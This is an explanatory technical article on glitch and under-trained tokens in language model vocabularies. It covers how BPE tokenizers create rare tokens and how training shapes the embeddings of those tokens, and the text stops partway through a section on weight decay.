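# Rare and Under-trained Tokens: Their Embedding Geometry and the Model Failures They Cause

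## Tokens, their vectors and the discovery of glitch tokens

A large language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is part of the tokenizer, a separate program that developers usually finalize before they train the model. Some tokens almost never appear in the training text, and a model can fail badly on them. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token, including the leading space, in the vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. In early 2023, when users asked a GPT-3 model to repeat that string, it answered "distribute".

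Posts in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) report that ChatGPT and the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 very reliably gave the wrong answer "distribute", while text-davinci-002 just as reliably gave another, "disperse". One poster used such answers to work out which instruction-tuned models came from which base model.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had found many of these tokens in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they were clustering the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J (an independent open model with GPT-2's tokenizer) when the same odd strings kept appearing. They used twelve differently worded prompts to ask a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions to repeat the strings, and it often replied with evasions or unrelated words. Their search produced 374 suspect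 tokens. They judged 133 of these "truly weird", by a working definition they admit is fuzzy, and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused group includes word fragments, such as "bsite" and "ignty", that the models could produce readily in context but not easily alone.

The name "glitch tokens" came from online discussion, and *solidgoldmagikarp iii glitch token archaeology* records it alongside "forbidden", "unspeakable" and "cursed" tokens. The problem continued after GPT-3, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

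### From text to token numbers

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Train It and Forget It* (2025) describes BPE as a greedy compression algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens in a sample of text into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary.

Suppose the sample contains "car" six times, "cart" four times and "art" three times, and the starting tokens are single letters. The most common pair is a + r, which occurs 13 times, so the first new token is "ar". The pair c + ar then occurs 10 times and is merged into "car". After that, car + t occurs four times and ar + t three times, so "cart" is added next and "art" last. Every word in the sample is now a single token. But "ar" stays in the vocabulary as an intermediate fragment, a token left over from earlier merges that no word in the sample uses any more.

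The tokenizer encodes new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them, so a given string always produces the same tokens. Small changes to the string can change the tokens. A leading space is usually part of the token, so "SolidGoldMagikarp" without a leading space is a different input from the famous string, which has one.

Byte-level BPE starts with the 256 possible byte values. Its vocabulary consists of those 256 tokens, one token for each merge, and any reserved special tokens, such as a marker for the end of a document (*Pruned BPE*, 2026). GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token. Each token has a number, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453.

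### From token numbers to probabilities

The model uses the number of each token in the prompt only to look up the token's row in a matrix that has one row per token. This row is the token's input embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model's layers transform the vector and combine it with information from the tokens before it. Their output at the last position of the prompt is a vector called the final hidden state, *h*.

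A second set of vectors turns *h* into a prediction. Every token *i* has an output embedding *u<sub>i</sub>*, and its score as the next token, its logit, is the dot product of *u<sub>i</sub>* with *h*: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*u<sub>i</sub>* · *h*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*u<sub>j</sub>* · *h*)

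*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes the same step as softmax(*W<sub>u</sub>e*), where *e* is the final vector and the matrix *W<sub>u</sub>*, also called the unembedding, stacks the output embeddings.

As an example, a model might have three tokens and vectors of only two numbers. If the prompt is " cat", the tokenizer turns it into number 0, the model looks up row 0 of its input matrix, say (0.5, −0.2), and the layers turn that row into *h* = (2, 1). The scores are then as follows.

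| Number | Token | Output embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | " cat" | (0, 1) | 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 11.8% |
| 1 | " sat" | (1, 1) | 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 | 87.6% |
| 2 | " Magikarp" | (−1, 0) | −1×2 + 0×1 = −2 | 0.6% |

The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. At a temperature setting of 0, it always picks the most probable token.

When " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in the prompt, GPT-3 receives row 43,453 of its embedding matrix, not the token's spelling. To repeat the string as one token, the layers have to turn that row into a hidden state that scores higher with output embedding 43,453 than with any of the other 50,256. The model could also write the string in smaller tokens, but only if it learned the token's spelling during training. Both methods require the token to have appeared often enough in the training data.

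### Lengths, angles and tied embeddings

Norm and cosine similarity are standard measures for comparing embeddings. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the table, the output embedding of " sat" has a norm of about 1.41, and the other two have a norm of 1. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). It is 0.71 between " sat" and " cat", and −0.71 between " sat" and " Magikarp". Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

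The centroid of a set of vectors is their average, here (0, 0.67). In GPT-J, Rumbelow and Watkins measured " SolidGoldMagikarp" at a distance of 0.063 from the centroid of the whole vocabulary, compared with 1.003 for the average token. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the anomalous tokens instead tended to be farthest from the centroid, so closeness to the centroid does not identify them in every model.

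Training sets all these vectors. They usually start as small random numbers, and each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step, a vector that training otherwise leaves alone shrinks to about 37% of its starting length in 10,000 steps.

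So far the input and output embeddings have been two separate matrices, called untied embeddings. With tied embeddings, one matrix serves as both. If the toy model's embeddings were tied, the vector (−1, 0), which gives " Magikarp" its low score as a prediction, would also be the layers' input when " Magikarp" appears in a prompt. In an untied model, a rare token's input and output vectors can be quite different.

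Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that embedding matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a very small research model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models tend to be the ones that tie their embeddings. GPT-2 and Gemma do, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion up. The small models SmolLM2 and Llama-3.2 also tie theirs, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), so practice varies within the Llama 3 generation.

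### Rare, unreachable and misbehaving tokens

"Glitch token", "under-trained token" and "unused token" refer to different properties, which need different tests, though writers on this subject often use the terms interchangeably.

An untrained token never occurred in the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses the term only when there is clear evidence of this. For example, many vocabularies include the byte values from 0xF5 to 0xFF, which are never used in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes.

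An under-trained token is one that appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn how to use it. There is no natural cut-off for "too rarely", so the number of under-trained tokens depends on the test used. Using a strict test, Land and Bartolo typically found that between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained.

A glitch token is one on which a model misbehaves. Land and Bartolo use the term for tokens nearly or entirely absent from training, which makes the cause part of the definition. A purely behavioural definition is more useful because it leaves the cause open to investigation. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) define glitch tokens behaviourally, by asking the model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. If the model fails any of these tasks, the token is a glitch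 token. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models with three tokenizers.

An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text. Tokenizing the token's own text tests for this without running the model. If the result is anything other than the token itself, no sequence of merges can produce it in any text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". If a developer later adds the tokens "infor" and "mation", the tokenizer will not use them for that word, because the older merges still run first.

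Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, are an exception. They skip the merges when a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry, so they can produce tokens that fail the test. Unreachable tokens are also not always untrained. Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks in the tokenizer of OLMo, an open model family, and many of them still appear in its training data. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

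The tokens that are rare in training and the tokens that cause misbehaviour overlap heavily, but they are not the same set. Whether a token is under-trained also depends on the model. Land and Bartolo's test confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, though all three share a tokenizer. They suggest that GPT-J and Phi-2 have more under-trained tokens probably because their training data was less like the text used to build the tokenizer.

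A token that confuses one model may cause another no trouble. Rumbelow and Watkins prompted three models to repeat each of 85 anomalous tokens, after showing them three examples of a string being repeated. GPT2-small repeated 18 of the tokens, GPT-J 17 and GPT2-xl 43. All three did far better on 100 ordinary English words, repeating 82, 100 and 98 respectively.

Some tokens fail the behavioural tests without being rare. Li and colleagues list "hierarchy" as a glitch token for GPT-3.5-turbo, which spelled it "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". They also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all the tokens in three widely used collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Those collections are not the data the models first trained on, so the count is only indirect evidence of how often glitch tokens appeared in training. Still, strings this common in ordinary chatbot text are unlikely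 to have been missing from the training data.

The totals depend heavily on the test used. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its 128,256 entries, after checking only the 2% that looked most suspicious based on the model's weights. Tang and colleagues ran the repeat, spell and count tasks on every token of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, and 22,026 tokens (17%) failed at least one. Some of that gap reflects ordinary weakness at spelling and counting, since 11,733 failed when repetition was the only task. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary, but 15,878 tokens failed at least one of the three tasks, over 6,000 fewer than in the 8B model. Many of the failures in the behavioural tests therefore depend on how capable the model is, and how often each token occurs in the training text would not predict them.

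## How a vocabulary comes to contain tokens that training rarely uses

A string becomes a token because it is common in the text that developers use to build the tokenizer. The model learns that token only if it is also common in the model's training text, which is usually a different body of text. The tokenizer's text is smaller, and it may be older, less thoroughly filtered, or chosen by another company. Land and Bartolo tested about two dozen open models and concluded that, apart from vocabulary size, how closely the two bodies of text match appears to matter most for the number of under-trained tokens.

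Even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data, the vocabulary would still contain rarely used tokens, because BPE keeps the intermediate fragments that it merges into longer tokens. Vocabularies also include some entries regardless of their frequency, such as single bytes and the special tokens that developers add by hand.

### Text that drops out between the two stages

Several of GPT-2's strangest tokens are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger numbers. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a post on where the strings came from, traces " TheNitromeFan", "Smartstocks", " davidjl" and others to the forum's chart of its most active members. The user behind " davidjl", davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Simon Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Other tokens come from software-generated text: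 attributes in the code of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable"), Minecraft logs ("ForgeModLoader") and files from the game Kerbal Space Program, which account for ten tokens. Another group comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

A common explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer on text that included all this, then filtered it out before training the model. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is the token " gmaxwell", guessed that this had happened to spam attacking him, though *SolidGoldMagikarp III* notes that other commenters disputed his account. But OpenAI's GPT-2 paper does not mention a separate sample for the tokenizer. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the forum writer Lao Mein (2024) reports finding the source of almost every token on the list by prompting GPT-2 and searching OpenWebText, a public recreation of its training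 data.

Much of this text was therefore probably in GPT-2's training data. That would fit with the fact that Land and Bartolo failed to confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-2. The famous failures came from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with GPT-2's vocabulary but on a much larger and different mix of text. For this token, the reused vocabulary explains the evidence at least as well as a filter does.

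Dirty data is easier to see in o200k, the vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024. Within days, the researcher Tianle Cai published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch", and experts it consulted blamed poor data cleaning. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

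Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label every o200k token with more than two Chinese characters. The experts counted 773 "polluted" tokens: 459 about online gambling, 219 about adult content, 47 about video sites, 14 about unofficial game servers and 34 that were merely odd. OpenAI's previous vocabulary, cl100k, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, had none. A fine-tuned model labelled the other vocabularies using search results, and found 48 such tokens in Qwen's, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's and 6 in Llama 3's. The model's counts are less certain than the experts', but labelling errors are very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

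Some of this spam appears on otherwise normal pages. In mC4, a public collection of web text, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with ordinary content in the middle and one gambling phrase repeated 67 times at the top and bottom. A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages can't remove this spam without also removing the news.

OpenAI may have removed the spam from GPT-4o's training data after building the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the spam stayed in the main training run and was missing only from later stages. Either possibility would help explain why GPT-4o correctly repeated only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese ones.

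They also estimate that pages related to one token, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They infer this from the token's ID number. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so a lower number implies a more frequent string, and they fitted that relationship on public datasets. But the number depends only on the text used to train the tokenizer. If OpenAI filtered the data afterwards, the 0.5% describes that text and not the data used to train GPT-4o.

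### Fragments left over from merging

In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090. GPT-2's numbers follow the order of its merges, so these two tokens come from consecutive merges. This means that once " TheNitrome" existed, the most common pair in the entire sample was " TheNitrome" + "Fan". The counts of successive merges barely differ this late in the process, so almost every " TheNitrome" must have had "Fan" after it.

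Suppose the sample contained " TheNitrome" 1,000 times, followed by "Fan" in 998 cases. The first merge creates the token " TheNitrome" with 1,000 uses, and the second replaces 998 of them with " TheNitromeFan". The two remaining uses are far too few to justify a vocabulary entry, but BPE never removes a token once it has been added. A developer couldn't simply delete " TheNitrome" either, because the tokenizer needs it to build " TheNitromeFan". When the full username appears in text, the tokenizer briefly forms " TheNitrome" (number 42,089) and then merges it into " TheNitromeFan" (number 42,090), so the model receives only the longer token.

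One long string can leave several fragments in the vocabulary. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" left "InstoreAndOnline", "oreAndOnline" and "oreAnd". The last of these occasionally appears elsewhere, since Lao Mein found it in programming names that contain "IgnoreAnd". In other cases the longest token is also rare, and both it and its fragments go untrained.

Lao Mein suggests using the gap between a fragment's token number and that of the longer token containing it as a warning sign, because a smaller gap means the fragment appeared less often by itself. The rule misses some cases, such as " practition". Its number is 17,629, thousands of places before " practitioners" (24,068) and " practitioner" (32,110), yet Lao Mein found only 13 uses of it in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneers". These two common words together accounted for nearly all of the fragment's occurrences,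 but each was less frequent than the fragment, so BPE added both much later.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common such fragments are. For each token they computed

*R* = *F*<sub>1</sub> / (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>)

where *F*<sub>1</sub> is how often the finished tokenizer outputs the token and *F*<sub>2</sub> is how often it outputs longer tokens built from it. In the made-up example above, " TheNitrome" has *R* = 2/1,000 = 0.002. A low ratio is not enough to condemn a token, because useful pieces such as "re" also spend most of their time inside longer ones. So they kept tokens that appear next to many different neighbours on both sides, and counted a token as a fragment only if its neighbours on at least one side were predictable. Typical fragments in Qwen's vocabulary are " includ", " delet" and " tremend".

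Using a large collection of English web text, they classed the following shares of each vocabulary's Latin-script tokens as fragments.

| Vocabulary | Latin-script tokens | Fragments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,376 | 4,784 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 4,686 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 7,966 | 8.1% |
| OpenAI o200k | 128,856 | 10,337 | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15,584 | 10.4% |

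The top two rows are not strictly comparable with the bottom three, because Sun and colleagues used different cut-offs for tokenizers that can build the same token in more than one way. The sample is also almost entirely English prose, so a token that stands alone in code or other languages could look like a fragment.

These shares are far above Land and Bartolo's figures for severely under-trained tokens, mainly because *R* is a proportion. A token that keeps only 2% of a very large number of occurrences may still appear often enough for the model to learn it. Typos and odd punctuation also make fragments reappear. For example, if someone types "asssembly", the tokenizer may split it into "ass" and "sembly".

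Fragments also occur in languages other than English. In Qwen's vocabulary, token 115,135 is the four-character Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing"). Token 115,134 is its first three characters, 莫名其, which never stand alone in Chinese.

### One file can be enough

BPE counts total occurrences, so a string that appears 1,000 times in one file counts as much as one that appears once in each of 1,000 files. For most models, nobody outside the company can check how often this matters, but the developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, published the text they used to train their tokenizer.

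Land and Bartolo searched that text for the sources of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens. Several long tokens, all pieces of lorem ipsum written without spaces, came from a single document that repeats it to show how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" came from one document with strings of encoded data. "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect, came from one source file that lists solutions to a Wordle game by dialect.

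GPT-2's vocabulary has a similar case involving a single website. It includes a series of tokens made of repeated "ÃÂ", each twice as long as the last, which is what BPE produces from a long run of the same characters. Lao Mein found 9,468 instances of a 64-character version in OpenWebText, all from archive.org. One page had about 200,000 characters of the repeated text.

### Borrowed and extended vocabularies

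Many developers reuse the tokenizer from an earlier model, so their vocabulary reflects somebody else's data. Land and Bartolo's counts of under-trained tokens let us compare models that share all or most of a vocabulary. They tested only about 2% of each vocabulary, the tokens that looked most suspicious, and counted a token as confirmed if the model almost never repeated it when prompted to.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
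|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built on the model's training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |
| StableLM2 12B | cl100k, slightly modified | 138 of 1,997 |
| Llama 3 8B | cl100k plus 28,000 tokens | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | cl100k, extended to over 150,000 tokens | 2,450 of 2,966 |

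GPT-NeoX and OLMo provide the clearest comparison. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset, the Pile, and the model had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo's developers used that tokenizer but trained on other data, and their model had 178. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence, because models with the same vocabulary can differ for other reasons. For instance, Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800.

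Few of these tokens remain in GPT-NeoX. The most consistent is "FFIRMED", and others are " taxp" and " affidav". All three look like fragments of longer words, which one would expect to be left over when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text.

Qwen1.5 is at the other extreme, with more than 80% of the tested tokens confirmed as under-trained, so the real total is probably well above 2,450. Some came from cl100k, and others are Alibaba's own additions, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. Llama 3's additions also include junk tokens, such as "krvldkf".

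The entries that these models share come from cl100k itself, whose junk tokens are mostly programming text, such as " ForCanBeConverted", "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". The way cl100k splits text makes some of them even rarer. Before merging, a tokenizer cuts text into chunks, and no token can span two chunks. OpenAI's rule for cl100k allows a chunk to begin with a single punctuation mark or a tab as well as a space. "$PostalCodesNL" is therefore a token only with the dollar sign attached. When the name follows a space instead, the tokenizer produces different tokens.

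### Bytes, partial characters and reserved entries

Some tokens are never used to encode any text. Of the 256 possible byte tokens, 13 stand for values that UTF-8 never uses. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma also have redundant byte tokens. For example, their vocabularies contain the letter "A" both as a character and as a byte, and the tokenizer always uses the character. But leaving out a byte that UTF-8 does use can cause errors. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte 0xF1, so its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

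In a byte-level tokenizer, an intermediate fragment can be a partial character. UTF-8 stores most Chinese characters as three bytes; 莫, for instance, is E8 8E AB. The tokenizer may merge E8 and 8E into a token before it adds AB, and that first token contains only two of the character's three bytes. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) counts 1,224 such tokens in Llama 3.1, 1,320 in Qwen2.5, 1,307 in Mistral-Nemo and 2,956 in Cohere's Command R, or about 1% of each vocabulary. Not all of them are under-trained, because the tokenizer needs some of them to write characters that have no token of their own.

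Developers also reserve empty entries so they can later add control markers without changing the size of the vocabulary. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, has 1,075 reserved placeholders, according to the documentation for *tiktoken 3.2.0* (Docs.rs, 2026), an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer software. However, Land and Bartolo found that markers expected to be untrained, such as the one for masked words, often appear to have been in the training data, probably because code and guides about language models mention them.

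The remaining rarely used tokens come from mistakes. Cohere added over 1,400 emoji tokens to Command R by hand, but the model's tokenizer cannot produce any of them. StableLM2's developers made their tokenizer split numbers into single digits but kept cl100k's multi-digit tokens, leaving them unused. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a Chinese-English model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a processing step turned the code for a line break, "\n", into a plain "n".

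### Vocabularies in use in 2026

The old entries have lasted because new models reuse old vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in August 2025 that GPT-5 and gpt-oss have the same polluted tokens as GPT-4o. A copy on GitHub (2026) of the changelog for tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, shows that version 0.12.0 added support for GPT-5, and lists no new vocabulary in that version or the next. The August 2026 release, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), still uses o200k as its example. None of this establishes which vocabulary GPT-6 has, and neither do the reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 that Tang and colleagues cite, since a new vocabulary would have junk tokens too.

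Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and still lists it for the later Claude Fable 5.1. It splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than the previous tokenizer did. There was probably an earlier change too, although Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, thought Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to switch. Land and Bartolo used Claude 2's tokenizer to find likely junk tokens such as "CandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. A new vocabulary can therefore remove particular junk tokens. Anthropic does not publish its current vocabulary, so outsiders cannot search it directly for new ones.

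A vocabulary built from scratch can still contain anomalous tokens. DeepSeek has its own vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes one of them, " Nameeee", which the models wrongly treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

### Useful by design, or an oversight?

Developers could easily remove rare entries before training, but a poster in the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* argues, as devil's advocate, that keeping them may be useful. If a spam phrase has its own token, the model can learn to ignore that token and still learn from the rest of the page, without the spam distorting the vectors of ordinary words. When the poster inserted junk tokens into "Paris is the capital of", GPT-2 mostly continued as if they were not there. An exception was "ertodd", part of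 a Bitcoin developer's username, after which some continuations turned to cryptocurrency.

These few completions from GPT-2, a small, old model, suggest that it learned to give some junk tokens little weight, but not that this improved the model or that anyone intended it. To show a benefit, someone would have to train the same model with and without the junk entries and compare the results. The idea also applies only to tokens that appear in training, so it cannot explain fragments or unreachable emoji.

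Someone in the thread suggested a simpler explanation, that OpenAI built the vocabulary before cleaning the data and never looked at the result. That fits the other cases better. Nobody would choose to give Java filler text its own tokens, and when Land and Bartolo reported that Gemma's tokenizer was splitting up its own HTML tags, the Gemma team released a fix.

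## Where training leaves the vector of a rare token

A junk token left in the vocabulary has a row in both the input and output embedding matrices, and both rows start as random numbers. Every prediction during training changes the output embeddings of all tokens, even those that never occur in the text, but a token's input embedding changes only when the token is in the prompt. A rare token's output vector can therefore move a long way while its input vector hardly moves, unless the model ties its embeddings, which makes the two the same vector.

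### The push on the output embedding

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, *c*. Inserting the softmax formula gives

*L* = −log *p<sub>c</sub>* = −*u<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + log Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*u<sub>j</sub>* · *h*)

The gradient of *L* with respect to an output embedding *u<sub>i</sub>* is the direction in which a change to *u<sub>i</sub>* raises the loss fastest. The first term contains *u<sub>i</sub>* only if *i* is the correct token, and then it contributes −*h*. The second term contributes exp(*u<sub>i</sub>* · *h*) divided by the whole sum, times *h*, which is *p<sub>i</sub>h*. Together,

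gradient on *u<sub>i</sub>* = (*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1[*i* = *c*]) *h*

where 1[*i* = *c*] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η. The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state, and every other token's vector moves away from it. If a token is never correct, its vector only ever moves away.

Suppose an unused token has a probability of 0.25, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, far higher than in practice. The step changes the token's vector by −0.1 × 0.25 × (2, 1) = (−0.05, −0.025). Its logit for the same hidden state changes by −0.05 × 2 − 0.025 × 1 = −0.125.

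If the correct token has a probability of 0.5, its vector moves by (0.1, 0.05). A third token with the remaining 0.25 moves as the unused one does, and the three moves add up to zero. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) points out that the gradients on the output embeddings always cancel in this way. It also notes that in an untied model, adding the same vector to every output embedding leaves the loss unchanged, because every logit shifts by the same amount. The loss therefore determines where a rare token's output vector lies relative to the others, but not how far it is from zero.

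Some models, including GPT-J and Phi-2, also add a learned constant to each token's logit. The gradient on that constant is the same bracketed term, without the factor *h*. In the example, the constant would fall by 0.025, which would lower the logit a fifth as much as the change in the vector does.

Most rare tokens do occur occasionally in the training text. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song et al., 2021) splits the gradient on such a token's vector into three parts. One part pulls the vector towards the hidden states for which the token is correct. The other two push it away from hidden states for which the correct token is a common one or a different rare one. The pull and the pushes roughly balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the text. For a token that never occurs, that frequency is zero, but softmax can't produce a probability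 of exactly zero from finite logits, so the push never fully stops.

To see which part of the gradient matters most, Yu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia articles and blocked different parts for the rarest 20% of the vocabulary. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens reduced perplexity on rare tokens from 814 to 645. Blocking the push from common tokens instead reduced it to just over a tenth of 645. Part of this improvement is mechanical, because without the push, rare tokens keep a higher probability everywhere, including where they are correct. But the experiment confirms that nearly all the push comes from ordinary text in which the rare token doesn't appear.

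### Why unused tokens drift together

Over many predictions, the output vector of an unused token moves by −η Σ *p h*, summed over all the hidden states *h* the model produces. These hidden states are the same for every unused token. Only the probabilities *p* differ, and they start out similar because all the vectors start small and random.

The hidden states are also not spread evenly around zero. If two of them are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the unused token has a probability of 0.25 each time, the two pushes are (−0.05, −0.025) and (−0.05, 0.025), which add up to (−0.1, 0). The second entries cancel and the first ones accumulate, so the token's vector drifts in the direction opposite to the average hidden state, as do the vectors of all other unused tokens.

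Land and Bartolo expect under-trained tokens to share a direction for this reason. They suggest the model may also learn to add a constant vector to its hidden states, which would give all these tokens very negative logits at once. The gradient on the hidden state *h* would contribute to this, since it pushes *h* away from the output vectors of wrong tokens. They call this account of training a working hypothesis.

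Under plain gradient descent, the drift gradually slows. Each step lowers the logit by η *p* ‖*h*‖², where ‖*h*‖ is the norm of the hidden state. In the example this is 0.5 × *p*, so the drop is 0.125 at a probability of 0.25 and 0.005 at a probability of 0.01. If nothing else changes, the probability takes about 200 steps to halve from 0.01 to 0.005, another 400 to halve again, and another 800 to halve a third time.

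If the developer also applies weight decay to the output matrix, the vector stops moving where the decay cancels the push. For decay strength λ, that point is about −(*p*/λ) times the average hidden state. The vector may be short there, but it still points away from the hidden states.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. If the gradient stays near 0.01 for one vector entry and near 0.0001 for another, Adam moves both by about one learning rate per step. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this scales up the updates of rare words compared with those of common ones. It also removes much of the slowdown, because a gradient that has become a hundred times smaller can still produce a step of nearly full size. The direction of the drift stays roughly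 the same, because updates to entries whose gradients keep changing sign still largely cancel. Adam can therefore move the vectors of unused tokens much further than the gradient alone would suggest, which also affects the rest of the vocabulary.

### Input embeddings that get no gradient

Changing the row of a token that is not in the prompt would not change the prediction, so the gradient on that row is exactly zero. In an untied model, the input vector of an unused token then has only two possible fates. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value. With weight decay applied to the whole matrix, each step multiplies it by (1 − ηλ), and after *t* steps the remaining fraction is

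(1 − ηλ)<sup>*t*</sup>

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its original length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which slows the shrinkage. If the average rate over the run is half as high, 22% remains.

By the same arithmetic, if a token appears only once every 100,000 steps, then between appearances decay erases 95% of what its input vector has learned.

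Lopardo and colleagues compared how much input and output embeddings change during training in an untied version of OLMo with 1 billion parameters. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity between a token's current vector and its starting vector was 0.87 for input embeddings and 0.56 for output embeddings. These averages include common tokens, so even input vectors that receive gradients move less than output vectors.

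They also plotted norm against token frequency after 10,000 steps. The input norms of both rare and common tokens were all between about 0.8 and 1.0. At the rates used above, decay would have removed only about a quarter of an unused vector's length by then. An unused token's input vector therefore becomes noticeably short only late in training, so someone who checks an early checkpoint could miss this sign.

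A token can also have a well-trained input vector and a poorly trained output vector. Jamba's start-of-text marker is the only one of its special tokens that Land and Bartolo found to be trained, yet the model never gave it a probability above about 10<sup>−8</sup> in their repetition tests. This is to be expected, because the marker appears at the start of documents, where the model constantly reads it but never has to predict it. Training therefore affects its output vector in the same way as that of a junk token.

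### Three ways of applying weight decay

If this derivation is right, the input norms of unused tokens should depend on whether the developer's code applies weight decay to unused rows. Land and Bartolo found three different arrangements among open models.

The developers of OLMo v1.7 applied weight decay to the embeddings, and the norms of its untrained tokens are near zero. OLMo v1 had no weight decay, and the norms of its untrained tokens are not near zero, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings to find its under-trained tokens.

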